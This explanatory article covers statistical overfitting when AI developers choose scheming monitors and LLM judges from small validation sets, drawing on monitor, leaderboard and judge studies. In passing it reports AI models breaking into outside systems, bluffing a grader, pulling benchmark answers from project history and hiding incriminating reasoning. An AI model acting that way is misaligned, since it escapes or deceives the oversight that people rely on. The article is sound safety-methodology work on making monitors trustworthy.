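# Overfitting when choosing trusted monitors and evaluators from small validation sets

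## What does it mean to choose a monitor or evaluator on validation data?

Companies that build AI systems rely on evaluators to check what their models do. An evaluator can be a monitor, a judge, or a human rater. A monitor is a system that reads another AI's activity and flags what looks harmful. A judge is a language model that grades or compares outputs in place of a person.

People usually choose an evaluator by running many versions on a limited set of cases with known answers, often called a validation set, and keeping the version with the best score. On average, that score is too high as an estimate of performance on new cases, because the version scored best partly by being good and partly because those particular cases happened to suit it. This is a form of overfitting, which means fitting a model or a choice to the accidents of one body of data.

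### What monitors, judges and reviewers do

Most monitoring concerns agents, which are language models that work through long tasks by running commands, editing files and calling other software. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) describes the typical arrangement, in which one frontier model reviews the actions of another and the reasoning text used to plan them. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) calls AI monitors the main oversight of the agents that developers deploy internally.

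Much of this checking happens after the agent has acted. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, by GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, describes the sequence at Anthropic and OpenAI. A monitor reads the transcript of the agent's actions and flags anything suspicious, then a human reviewer looks at the flagged activity and decides what to do. There can be several stages before the human response. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists probes on a model's internal activations, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation.

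In 2026, Anthropic searched more transcripts than any team of people could have read. Its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests because a misconfiguration left them connected to the internet when they were supposed to be isolated. To look for further cases, the company scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, then had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search found the four incidents already on record and nothing else as severe.

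Judges do similar work on a model's answers and conversations. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes using reasoning models to review real interactions, detect where a model did something wrong and diagnose the failure. Judges also assign rewards during training, where their mistakes affect what the model learns. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) mentions a case from Anthropic's training in which a model stated a wrong answer so confidently that the grader model accepted it.

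A monitor's verdicts also serve as measurements. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its model GPT-6 Astra reports a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra drew roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misbehaviour as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. This means Astra misbehaved about half as much only if the monitor catches the same share of misbehaviour from both models. It may not, because the same document reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its reasoning. Interpreting such a comparison therefore requires knowing how good the monitor is.

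### Why there are many versions to choose from

A monitor of this kind is easy to vary. Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents*, define a monitor as a language model and the prompt that tells it what to look for, so changing either one produces a different monitor. They wrote or generated 15 prompts and tried each with three models, which made 45 candidate monitors. They then refined promising prompts for up to three rounds, with five new variations in each round. Developers can also vary how much of the transcript the monitor sees, whether it sees the agent's reasoning, and how suspicious a transcript must look before it is flagged.

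Nobody can tell by reading two sensible prompts which will catch more, and the difference can be large, so it makes sense to test several on labelled cases and choose the one that does best. Selection continues after a monitor is in use. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic has said it occasionally updates the filters in its monitoring pipeline without evaluating the effect on recall. Each update replaces one candidate with another. Hiring human raters based on a test with known answers is the same kind of selection.

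### How to score a monitor

Recall and the false positive rate measure how well a monitor performs. Positives are the labelled cases that contain the behaviour the monitor should catch, and recall is the share of positives that it flags. If the monitor flags 32 of 40 positives, its recall is 80% and its miss rate is the remaining 20%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. A monitor that flags 20 of 2,000 harmless transcripts has a false positive rate of 1%.

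When harmful transcripts are rare, even a 1% false positive rate can produce far more false alarms than correct detections. If 100 of a million transcripts contain something harmful, a monitor with 80% recall and a 1% false positive rate flags 80 of them, along with about 10,000 harmless ones. Storf and colleagues make this point about scheming, an AI's covert pursuit of goals its developers don't share. They expect scheming to be rare, so whether human auditors can use a monitor at all depends on its false positive rate.

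Most monitors produce a score, and someone then sets a threshold for flagging. Storf and colleagues had theirs give a suspicion score from 1 to 10. With a threshold of 1, every transcript is flagged, so recall and the false positive rate are both 100%. Raising the threshold lowers both, though in a good monitor the false positive rate falls much faster. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false positive rate for every possible threshold. The area under the curve (AUROC) is the chance that a randomly picked positive gets a higher score than a randomly picked harmless case, with ties counting half. A perfect monitor has an AUROC of 1, and one that guesses at random has an AUROC of 0.5.

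A monitor can have a good AUROC because it performs well at thresholds nobody would use. Storf and colleagues therefore counted only the part of the curve where the false positive rate is below 20%, and rescaled it so that a perfect monitor still gets 1 while random guessing gets 0.1. What follows depends less on which measure the developer uses than on the developer choosing the candidate with the highest value.

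### Selection set, confirmation set, inflation and regret

A selection set contains the labelled cases used to choose among candidates. A confirmation set contains labelled cases that played no part in the choice, and the developer scores only the chosen candidate on it. Storf and colleagues kept selection and test data strictly separate. They selected monitors on 2,000 synthetic transcripts and tested them on 7,500 others, which they also excluded from a preliminary study of how much selection data they needed.

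True performance is the rate a candidate would achieve over an unlimited supply of new cases of the same kind. It can't be observed directly, but a confirmation set gives an estimate of it. The estimate will be noisy if the set is small, but it isn't biased upward, because luck on those cases didn't affect which candidate was chosen.

With these terms, the two things that can go wrong in a choice have exact definitions:

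- Inflation is the chosen candidate's score on the selection set minus its true performance.
- Regret is the true performance of the best candidate in the pool minus the true performance of the chosen one.

Inflation and regret are easy to confuse. Suppose the chosen monitor has 90% recall on the selection set but a true recall of 82%, and the best candidate has a true recall of 85%. Inflation is the 8 points by which the developer overestimates the chosen monitor's recall, and regret is the 3 points of recall lost by not choosing the best candidate. Inflation can be large even when the developer does choose the best candidate.

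### Why positives are scarce

Harmless transcripts are easy to collect because ordinary work produces them constantly, but transcripts of real incidents (positives) can be very rare. If one transcript in 50,000 contains an incident, a team that labels transcripts at random has to label about two million to find 40. Anthropic's search for one family of incident covered 481 million transcripts and ended with four. Anthropic could report that the search re-identified all four, but four positives are weak evidence of high recall, because a search that catches any given incident only 80% of the time would still find all four in about 41% of attempts.

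Developers can substitute synthetic attacks, which are transcripts constructed to contain the kind of harmful action a misaligned AI might take. GovAI reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic test their monitors this way. Storf and colleagues did much the same, because current models rarely scheme on their own. They gave agents an ordinary task in a working software environment and, for the positive examples, added a secret harmful task. They then checked automatically whether the agent had completed the secret task, and discarded the roughly 49% of those runs in which it hadn't. Positive examples still made up half of the final test set, at about 3,750 transcripts.

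A developer can get thousands of positives by generating them synthetically, but it can't easily get thousands that resemble real attacks. GovAI warns in its recommendations that catch rates on synthetic attacks are informative only to the extent that the attacks are realistic.

Real incidents can be used for validation only if somebody noticed them. OpenAI has reported that its monitor flags every transcript that employees flagged independently. GovAI replies that this result is not very informative if employees catch only the obvious cases. A developer that uses only confirmed, realistic incidents will often have just a few dozen, and these may be the easier ones to detect.

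A labelled set can be large overall and still give an imprecise estimate of recall. If 2,000 of its 2,040 transcripts are harmless, only the other 40 provide any information about recall. Suppose a monitor has a true false positive rate of 1% and a true recall of 80%. Its measured false positive rate will typically be within about 0.2 percentage points of the true rate, but the typical error in its measured recall will be more than 6 points.

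### Fifty monitors and forty incidents

Suppose a developer has 50 candidate monitors and a selection set of 40 confirmed incidents and 2,000 harmless transcripts. Every candidate has a true recall of 80%, though the developer doesn't know this. Each one catches any given incident with probability 0.8, independently of the other candidates. (Independence is a simplification, since real candidates tend to miss the same cases.) The developer runs all 50 on the selection set, keeps the one with the highest measured recall and records that figure.

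These monitors are equally good, so regret is zero whichever one the developer chooses. The recall the developer records can still be wrong, for any of four reasons.

Distribution shift is a difference between the labelled cases and the cases met in use. For example, the 40 incidents might all come from short coding tasks, while the agents now work for days at a time. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a similar case, in which limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks revealed failures that the existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured, and the company paused access. With synthetic positives, the shift is present from the start. AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026) found that the same monitor's miss rate can vary greatly with the method of generating the attacks. A confirmation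 set from the same source as the selection set won't reveal the shift, because it has the same peculiarities.

Leakage happens when labelled cases get into a candidate's training. If the model behind one of the monitors was trained on the transcripts of the 40 incidents, that monitor might catch them without being any better at catching new ones. A related fault is leaving the answers within reach during the test. *Hodoscope* (2026), which presents a tool for finding unusual agent behaviour without labelled examples, found this fault in Commit0, a coding benchmark. The project history still contained the correct code and agents could recover it, which inflated the scores of five models. Here too, a second batch of cases helps only if it is free of the same fault.

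Sampling error occurs even when the data has no flaws. Suppose a developer measures a single monitor, chosen in advance, whose true recall is 80%. On average it catches 32 of the 40 incidents, but the count varies from one set of 40 to another. More than nine times in ten, it falls between 28 and 36, which gives a measured recall of 70% to 90%. The measurement is about as likely to underestimate the monitor's recall as to overestimate it, and the error shrinks as the validation set includes more incidents.

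That harmless noise becomes inflation from selection when the developer measures 50 monitors and keeps the one with the highest score. The developer rejects candidates that catch 29 incidents and chooses the one that catches 37. In this example, the top measured recall averages about 93%, though no candidate's true recall is above 80%, and the difference is entirely luck. Unlike leakage and shift, this error would show up on a fresh set of cases of the same kind, where the winner would catch about 32 in 40.

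Because the developer overestimates recall by 13 points, it believes the miss rate, which is the figure that matters for safety, is 7% when it is 20%. If the agents go on to take 500 harmful actions, the developer expects 35 to get past the monitor, but 100 do, almost three times as many. If the developer used the 93% to decide how much access to give its agents, or how few people to keep on review, it overestimated how much protection the monitor provides.

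## How much does picking the top scorer overstate its reliability?

With 50 equally good monitors and 40 incidents, the winner's measured recall was 13 percentage points too high on average. The size of the overstatement depends on how many candidates the developer compares, how noisy each score is and how much the candidates' true recall differs. It is simplest to calculate when the developer fixes the pool in advance, scores every candidate once and keeps the top scorer.

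### Why the highest score is biased upward

One monitor's score, taken alone, is unbiased, which means that over many sets of incidents it would average out to the monitor's true recall. The highest score in a comparison tends to overstate the winning monitor's recall.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this problem in decision analysis, where an analyst estimates the value of several options and recommends the one with the highest estimate. The paper defines an option's true value as what the analyst would find with unlimited time and money. Real studies have limited time and money, so their estimates contain errors. If someone always takes the option with the highest estimate, its true value will be lower than the estimate on average, even if every estimate is unbiased.

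Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019) contain a short proof. Call the candidate with the highest score W, for winner, and the candidate with the highest true recall B, for best. They may be the same monitor.

- W's score is at least as high as B's score, because W won.
- B's score equals B's true recall on average, because luck on the test had no part in making B the best.
- B's true recall is at least as high as W's.

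So W's score is, on average, at least as high as W's true recall. It is too high on average whenever chance can leave the best candidate with less than the top score.

### How the error grows with the size of the pool

If all the candidates are equally good and their errors are independent, the winner's lead is pure luck. Its size depends on how far the largest of several random numbers tends to lie above the average.

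Statisticians measure this with κ(K), the expected maximum of K random draws from a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For one draw, κ is 0. Smith and Winkler report values of 0.56 for two draws, 0.85 for three, 1.16 for five and 1.54 for ten. It is about 2.25 for 50 draws and 3.24 for 1,000. The inflation grows fastest over the first few candidates, so a developer that compares five monitors already has about half the inflation it would get from comparing 50.

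To turn κ(K) into points of recall, multiply it by the noise in one candidate's score:

inflation ≈ σ·κ(K)/√n

Here n is the number of positives and σ is the standard deviation of the result on a single positive. A monitor either catches an incident or misses it, so σ is √(p(1−p)), where p is its true recall. For a recall of 80%, σ is 0.4.

Many papers replace κ(K) with √(2 ln K), which is easier to calculate but too large for pools of ordinary size. For 50 candidates, it gives 2.80 instead of 2.25. For four, it gives 1.67 instead of 1.03, as Hu and Tang (2026) point out in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, a study of language models that rewrite their own instructions.

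In the example of 50 monitors and 40 incidents, the noise in each score is 0.4/√40, or 6.3 percentage points. Multiplying this by 2.25 shows that the winning score is inflated by 14 points, to about 94%.

The exact answer is slightly lower because the number of incidents caught follows a binomial distribution, which can't go above 40. A single monitor with 80% recall has a 2.8% chance of catching 37 or more of the 40 incidents, but with 50 such independent monitors, the chance that at least one does is 76%. Repeating this calculation for every possible count gives an average winning score of about 93%.

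The approximation is less accurate with fewer incidents. With 20, it predicts an average winning score just above 100%, which is impossible; the exact average is 97%. One monitor with 80% recall has a 1.2% chance of catching all 20 incidents. Among 50 such monitors, there is about a 44% chance that at least one catches them all, so a developer could easily choose a monitor that has a perfect validation score but misses one attack in five.

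### How much of a high score is real

Real candidates differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is deserved. To work out how much, treat each score as the sum of the pool's average recall, the candidate's true difference from that average, and an error. Let s be the standard deviation of the true differences and e the standard deviation of the errors. If they are independent, the variance of the scores is s² + e². The share of this variance that comes from real differences is the reliability ratio:

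reliability ratio = s²/(s² + e²)

When both the differences and the errors follow bell curves, this ratio is also the fraction of a candidate's lead that the developer should expect to see again on new cases. Hu and Tang relate it to the breeder's equation in genetics, which predicts how much of selected parents' advantage will appear in their offspring.

Suppose the true recalls of the 50 monitors average 80%, with a standard deviation of 5 points. Sampling noise has a standard deviation of 6.3 points, so the reliability ratio (the share of the variance in scores that comes from true differences) is 25/(25 + 40), or about 0.38. A monitor that scores 95% is 15 points above the average, but only about 6 of those points are likely to be real, so its expected true recall is about 86%.

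This estimate applies equally to the winner and to any other candidate that scores 95%. Once the developer knows the pool's average and spread, the other monitors' scores add no information about this one. Smith and Winkler recommend the same kind of adjustment, which combines each estimate with what the analyst believed about the options beforehand. The developer still has to estimate s. One way is to subtract the noise variance from the variance of the observed scores and take the square root, so a pool whose scores have a standard deviation of 8.1 points would have a true spread of about 5.

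The ratio also gives the inflation for a pool of unequal candidates. The winning score is on average κ(K)·√(s² + e²) above the pool's average, and the fraction e²/(s² + e²) of that lead is luck. Multiplying the two gives

inflation ≈ κ(K)·e²/√(s² + e²)

As the spread among candidates (s) grows, the winning score rises but its inflation falls. With a spread of 5 points, the formula gives an inflation of 11 points, compared with 14 when the candidates are equal. The true inflation is lower, about 9 points, again because recall can't exceed 100%.

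### Inflation compared with regret

The table below gives inflation and regret (the recall lost by not choosing the best monitor) for a pool of 50 monitors with an average recall of 80%, tested on 40 incidents. For every row except the first, the calculation assumes that true recalls follow a beta distribution, which is limited to values between 0% and 100%.

| Spread of true recall | Average winning score | Winner's true recall | Inflation | Regret |
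|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 93% | 80% | 13 points | 0 points |
| 2 points | 93% | 81% | 12 points | 3 points |
| 5 points | 95% | 86% | 9 points | 4 points |
| 10 points | 99% | 94% | 5 points | 3 points |

When the candidates are nearly equal, inflation is close to its maximum, but regret is small because a wrong choice loses little. When the candidates differ greatly, the best ones usually score near the top, so inflation and regret both shrink.

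Regret is largest in between, when the real differences are about as large as the noise. The differences are then big enough to matter but too small for the test to detect reliably. Under the bell-curve model, regret peaks when s is about 0.8 times e, which is 5 points in this example, so the pool with a 5-point spread is close to the worst case. With that pool, the developer overestimates its monitor's recall by 9 points and gets 4 points less recall than a better choice would have provided. With fewer incidents, the noise is larger and both errors can grow.

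Smith and Winkler's own example shows the same pattern with three options. They spaced the true values equally and measured everything in units of the noise in one estimate. Smith and Winkler's *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) gives the right figures:

- With a gap of 0.2 between neighbouring options, the analyst picks the best one only 42% of the time, but a wrong choice costs at most 0.4. The average disappointment is 0.84.
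- With a gap of 1, the analyst picks the best one 73% of the time and the average disappointment is 0.54.
- With a gap of 3, the analyst is right 98% of the time and the average disappointment is 0.07.

The original paper understated these disappointments because of a simulation error. For a gap of 1, it gave 0.22 instead of 0.54. Ben-Haim's notes still reproduce the old figures, which may mislead readers into thinking that modest differences between candidates nearly remove the problem.

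The proof about W and B also shows that the winner's score is on average at least as high as the best candidate's true recall, provided each candidate's score is unbiased. Subtracting the winner's true recall from the first quantity gives inflation, and subtracting it from the second gives regret, so average inflation is at least as large as average regret. A developer that finds little inflation on a confirmation set therefore has some reassurance about its choice. Large inflation is weaker evidence of a bad choice, because it also occurs when all the candidates are equally good.

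Testing candidates still helps. In the pool with a 5-point spread, the top scorer has a recall of 86%, compared with an average of 80% for a monitor picked at random. But it would be a mistake to report the top scorer's recall as 95%.

### Candidates that make the same mistakes

The calculations so far assume that chance affects each monitor's score independently. This is unlikely for monitors that share a model or prompt, as many of Storf and colleagues' 45 candidates did.

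Smith and Winkler explain the effect of shared errors with an analyst choosing between two equally good options. The analyst is equally likely to overestimate or underestimate each option by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one estimate is too high, in which case the analyst picks an overestimated option. If the errors are identical, the chance is only 50%, and the selected estimate is right on average.

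If the candidates are equally good and every pair has errors with correlation ρ, the inflation is √(1−ρ) times what it would be with independent errors. Error that all candidates share raises or lowers every score together, so it doesn't affect which one wins. In the example, a correlation of 0.5 reduces the inflation from about 14 points to about 10, and a correlation of 0.8 reduces it to about 6.

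The shared error, which is ordinary sampling error, is still there, however. If the 40 incidents happen to be easy, all 50 monitors will score too high, including the winner. Correlation between the candidates reduces the bias in the winner's score, but it doesn't make that score any more precise than a single monitor's.

### Unequal numbers of test cases

Sometimes a developer tests some candidates more thoroughly than others, perhaps because those candidates are cheaper to run or have been around longer. The highest score then tends to come from the least-tested candidates, because their scores vary the most.

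Suppose the developer tests 25 monitors on 160 incidents each and another 25 on only 10 incidents each. All 50 have a true recall of 80%. The best score in the first group averages about 86%. In the second group, there is a 94% chance that at least one monitor catches all 10 incidents. If the developer picks the top scorer, it will almost always be a monitor tested on only 10 incidents.

The rule can also favour worse monitors. If the lightly tested ones have a true recall of 75%, there is a 77% chance that at least one gets a perfect score, and at least one will almost certainly score 90% or higher. The developer then loses 5 points of recall nearly every time, and overestimates the winner's recall by more than 20 points. Pulling each score toward the average according to its reliability ratio would reduce this problem, because a score based on 10 incidents would move much further than one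 based on 160.

### Tuning the alarm threshold on the same incidents

Suppose the developer wants a recall of 95% and sets each monitor's alarm threshold just low enough to flag 38 of the 40 incidents. Every monitor then has a measured recall of 95% because of how its threshold was set.

For a single monitor, this does little harm. If no two incidents get the same score, a threshold set this way will catch an average of 38/41, or about 93%, of new incidents.

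The harm comes when the developer does this for 50 monitors and keeps the one with the lowest false positive rate. If the monitors are again equally good with independent errors, and there are enough harmless transcripts to measure false positive rates precisely, the monitor with the lowest rate is the one with the strictest threshold. Its threshold is strict because its scores on these incidents happened to be unusually high. On new incidents, its recall is the lowest of the 50, averaging about 81%, compared with 95% on the selection set.

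So the inflation is about 14 points, as large as before, even though the developer never compared the monitors on recall. If the developer had fixed the thresholds in advance, choosing by false positive rate would not have biased the recall figure.

### Russo and Zou's bound

This difference between fixed and tuned thresholds is an instance of a general result. Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, asked how far the error in a reported result can grow when the data influenced which result the analyst reported. Their answer depends on how closely the choice follows the noise in the scores:

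average inflation ≤ σ·√(2I/n)

As before, σ/√n is the noise in one score. The mutual information I between the choice and the scores measures how much someone would learn about which candidate wins by seeing the scores on this particular set of cases. The candidates' true performance is fixed, so only the noise varies between sets. The bound holds if extreme noise values are no more common than in a normal distribution with standard deviation σ/√n.

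If the developer chooses a monitor before seeing any scores, or by something unrelated to the noise in recall, such as running cost, I and the bias are both zero. At the other extreme, if K equally good candidates have independent errors and the developer takes the top scorer, I is ln K. The bound is then σ·√(2 ln K/n), the source of the common shorthand for κ(K). For 50 candidates with normal noise of 6.3 points, the upper bound on the inflation is 17.7 points, and the actual inflation is 14.

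Most real choices lie between these extremes. If one monitor is much better than the rest, it will win on almost any set of incidents, so the noise barely affects the choice and I is small. Russo and Zou simulated this with 1,000 candidates, one of which had a higher true value than the others. As they increased its advantage from one to four times the noise, both the bound and the actual bias fell.

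If a developer shortlists the best 5 of 50 equally good monitors instead of keeping only the top scorer, the bound on their average inflation uses ln(50/5) in place of ln 50. This lowers the bound modestly, from 17.7 points to 13.6. When candidates have unequal noise, the relevant σ is an average over the candidates that tend to win, which explains why the lightly tested monitors inflated the top score so much.

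The bound can be far too pessimistic. Russo and Zou describe a rule that uses the luck in one score to choose among other, unrelated candidates. Under this rule, I is large but the bias is zero. The bound is also hard to calculate, because the developer would need to know how its choice would have varied on other sets of cases. It is more useful for recognising which ways of choosing are risky than for correcting a particular score.

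### The Leaderboard Illusion

The best-known dispute over this effect in AI concerns Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare answers from two anonymous AI models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which accounts for the strength of each opponent. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies privately tested many unreleased variants there and could publish only the best one's score. Between January and March 2025, Meta tested 27 private variants shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google tested 10. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models also compete on the site.

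The Leaderboard Illusion couldn't measure how much of any published Chatbot Arena rating was luck, because the private variants' scores weren't available. Instead, it reports a small experiment in which two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B were submitted to the site, which wasn't told they were the same. The copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model received 1059 and 1097.

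The gap between the identical copies is well within the noise. LMArena, the site's operator, pointed out in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that each rating had an uncertainty of about 20 points either way. But a company that is allowed to publish whichever copy did better still gains from this noise. If the uncertainty is a 95% interval, the standard error is about 11 points, and choosing the better of two identical copies adds about 6 points to the published rating on average.

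The two sides disagreed most about the size of the effect. In one simulation, Singh and colleagues gave the variants different true strengths. Their paper reports the gain inconsistently, as about 50 points from 20 variants in one place and about 100 points from 10 variants in another. LMArena objected that the result depends almost entirely on how much variation in strength the researchers assumed. The technical note *Feedback on Figure 7* makes the same criticism.

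The estimates are much closer for identical variants. With 3,000 votes per variant, Singh and colleagues estimated the noise at 6.34 rating points and the inflation from 50 variants at 17.7. They used the approximation √(2 ln K). The exact expected maximum gives about 14, and LMArena's own analysis gives about 11. For 27 identical variants, the exact expected maximum gives an inflation of about 13 points. In the experiment with identical copies, a gap of 17 points corresponded to four places on the leaderboard.

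When variants differ in true strength, part of the winner's lead is real, and the reliability ratio gives the expected share. Singh and colleagues give an example of 50 variants whose true strengths have a spread of 20 points, and calculate a "bias" of about 56 points. The exact expected maximum puts the winner's rating about 47 points above the average variant's. The reliability ratio is 0.91, so about 43 of those points are real and only 4 are inflation. The 56-point figure includes both the winner's real advantage and its luck, which is why their formula predicts a bias even with unlimited votes.

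LMArena is therefore right that a large gain from private testing has to come mostly from a better model, at least by the standard of Arena votes. It argues that helping companies find their best model is good. Singh and colleagues still have a point about fairness, since a company that tests 27 variants benefits from both the real gain and the luck, which gives it an advantage over a competitor that submits one model. LMArena replied that any company may test several variants, subject to capacity.

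The inflation also fades after release, because users keep voting and the new votes, which had no part in the choice, work like a confirmation set. LMArena said it would mark a published score as provisional until it had 2,000 fresh votes if the company had tested more than 10 models in parallel. But if the site pools the old votes with the new ones, a model chosen on 2,000 votes that then receives 2,000 more will still have about half of its original inflation.

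## What happens when AI monitors and judges are chosen this way?

Storf and colleagues ran the most direct test of choosing a monitor by its score. They used synthetic transcripts to choose monitors that detect scheming, then tested those monitors on more realistic transcripts. Studies of judges mostly find a different problem. Developers tend to pick the judge that agrees most with human labels, but high agreement can be a poor guide to how useful a judge will be.

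### Choosing a monitor for scheming

Storf and colleagues generated their synthetic transcripts with two pipelines. In STRIDE, one language model wrote a whole transcript at once, including the agent's commands and the computer's replies, and revised it until a second model rated it realistic. In Gloom, one model acted as the agent while another simulated the computer system, so the transcript grew turn by turn. Each pipeline supplied 1,000 transcripts, half of which contained scheming. The 7,500 test transcripts came from ControlArena, a codebase for running agents in working software environments, and covered five settings, such as editing cloud configurations and handling email.

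For each pipeline, the researchers scored their 45 combinations of prompt and model and kept the one with the highest partial AUROC, which is the average share of scheming a monitor catches at false positive rates below 20%. On the test set, the monitor chosen on Gloom scored 0.853 and the one chosen on STRIDE scored 0.866, while random guessing would score 0.10. An appendix gives slightly higher scores, 0.863 and 0.889, for the two prompts the paper recommends from this search.

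Choosing prompts by score did help. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the monitoring model, the researchers compared the prompts that ranked worst, middle and best on each synthetic set. Prompts that ranked higher on STRIDE also scored higher on the test. The best prompt on Gloom scored lower on the test than the middle one, although their error bars overlapped. Gloom scores could therefore be used to weed out bad prompts, but not to reliably identify the best of the decent ones.

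The researchers then tried to improve the winning monitors. They looked at transcripts that one monitor had misjudged, found another monitor that had judged them correctly, and added the missing reasoning to the first monitor's prompt. They wrote each addition in five strengths, from a gentle hint to a strict rule, and kept the version that scored best. They also used GEPA and MIPROv2, two programs that rewrite prompts automatically.

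Refinement raised test scores when it started from a one-sentence prompt that only asked for a suspicion score. When it started from the best prompt already found, it mostly did not help or lowered the test score. In one such run on Gloom, manual refinement improved the score on the synthetic transcripts but not on the test. Storf and colleagues compare the process to whack-a-mole. A new instruction changes how the monitor reads every transcript, so fixing one kind of mistake tends to cause another.

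The one exception was manual refinement on STRIDE, which gave a statistically significant improvement over the best prompt from the simple search. The researchers treat this as an isolated result but suggest that STRIDE may tolerate more optimisation than Gloom before overfitting begins.

The ceiling may also be less firm than the paper's summary implies. The paper's highest test score is 0.895, which is 0.03 above the score of the prompt that the simple search found on Gloom. The researchers got the higher-scoring prompt by refining the one-sentence version by hand on Gloom. Picking out a prompt for its test score inflates that score, but with about 3,750 positives the inflation is probably below 0.02.

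### Overfitting to the cases and overfitting to the style

A monitor chosen on synthetic transcripts may be overfitted to the particular 1,000 transcripts used to select it, in which case its score would fall on another 1,000 from the same pipeline. It may instead be overfitted to features that the pipeline's transcripts share and real ones lack. Its score would then stay about the same on the second batch and fall only on transcripts from other sources.

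Choosing among 45 candidates probably caused only minor overfitting to the particular cases. In their preliminary study, Storf and colleagues found that the ranking of prompts settled at about 1,000 transcripts. A rough calculation also suggests that the overfitting was minor. The paper's confidence intervals imply that a partial AUROC measured on 1,000 transcripts has a standard error of 0.01 to 0.03. If all 45 candidates were equally good and their errors were independent, the winner's score would be inflated by about 0.03 to 0.06. The actual inflation should be well below that, because the candidates differed a lot in quality and many shared a model or a prompt.

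Overfitting to style is harder to rule out. The researchers read the heavily optimised prompts and found signs that later changes exploited quirks of the synthetic data. One automatically optimised prompt in the appendix contains detailed advice on content moderation and recruitment, which helps little with the test tasks because they mostly involved command lines, cloud settings and office work.

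Storf and colleagues also chose a monitor using 1,000 ControlArena transcripts that weren't in the test set. That monitor scored 0.81 (95% confidence interval 0.79 to 0.83), no better than the monitors chosen on synthetic data. If style were the whole explanation, it should have scored higher. The experiment used only some of the five settings and one round of refinement, so the result weakens the style explanation but doesn't rule it out.

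Another possible explanation is that prompts give too little control over a monitor's behaviour. To check, the researchers ran a pilot that included fine-tuning (further training of the model itself). They used Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, because the companies behind the leading closed models rejected training data about scheming. Choosing the best of the 15 prompts raised the test score by 0.19 over the untuned monitor. Manual refinement, automated optimisation and fine-tuning did not improve it significantly further. The fine-tuned monitor scored 0.907, well inside the confidence interval for the best prompt.

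More aggressive fine-tuning was clearly harmful. The model learned the training labels so thoroughly that it gave about 87% of the validation transcripts a score of either 1 or 10. This removed most of the intermediate scores, which a developer needs to set a threshold with few false alarms. The pilot tested one model with simple training methods, and the researchers regard its result as a lower bound on what fine-tuning could achieve.

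Storf and colleagues also suggest that the monitors may be limited by their input, which includes an agent's actions but not its reasoning. The two pipelines produced very different transcripts yet led to similar ceilings, which fits this explanation.

In the pilot, the best prompt scored 0.99 in the command-line setting but only 0.75 in a setting where agents edit the code used to run or evaluate AI models. That gap is far larger than the differences between the optimised monitors' overall scores, so a developer whose agents mostly do one kind of work would learn little from a monitor's average score.

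### Choosing a judge by its agreement with people

To choose a judge, a developer usually collects human ratings of some AI outputs and combines them into one label per output, for example by majority vote or averaging. Each candidate judge rates the same outputs, and the developer picks the judge whose ratings agree best with the labels.

*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) tested 54 language models as judges by having them rate 1,994 answers, each of which three people had also rated. The three highest correlations with the average human rating were 0.880, 0.879 and 0.879. With this many answers, the standard error of each correlation is about 0.005, so the order of the top three could easily be luck. Choosing the wrong one would matter little, because judges this close together are about equally good by this measure. Picking the highest score also inflates the estimate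 of that judge's quality only slightly. Noise is a much smaller problem for a developer with a few thousand labelled answers than for one with 40 confirmed incidents.

A judge that marks every answer too harshly by the same amount can still correlate perfectly with human ratings, and more data can't fix this. Han and colleagues therefore checked judges in two steps. They first required a correlation of at least 0.80, then measured Cohen's kappa, the rate of exact agreement corrected for chance. Of the 36 models that passed the first step, only 27 passed the second. The same three models led on both measures, so in this case the second step mattered more for rejecting weaker judges than for choosing the best one.

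### When human raters must choose one answer

Choosing the judge that agrees most with human labels can also favour the wrong judge when a question has more than one reasonable answer. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studied ratings that force people to pick a single option. For example, a comment might be toxic on one reading and harmless on another. A person who sees both readings might usually answer "not toxic", while a judge that also sees both might usually answer "toxic". Their labels differ even though they interpret the comment the same way. Another judge may match the human labels more often while interpreting the comments less like people do.

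Guerdan and colleagues tested five judges on Civil Comments, a public collection of online comments with human toxicity ratings. The usual measure, agreement with the majority label, always selected Claude Sonnet 3.5. Whether this was the right choice depended on how often people who didn't choose "toxic" would also have accepted it as a reasonable answer, which the labels don't record.

The researchers varied this proportion and measured how consistently each judge's decisions to allow or block a comment matched those of the human raters. At zero, Sonnet was by far the better choice, with a consistency score of 0.61 to Mistral Small's 0.06. At 30%, Mistral Small was better, with 0.84 to Sonnet's 0.55. The study had no direct human data on the true proportion, so the researchers measured it in the judges' own answers to check which values were plausible. They found 32% for Sonnet, 44% for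 Mistral Small, and 11% or less for the other three judges.

The published version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, extends the work to 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. It found that judges chosen by the usual method performed up to 31% worse than judges chosen by letting raters mark every answer they considered reasonable.

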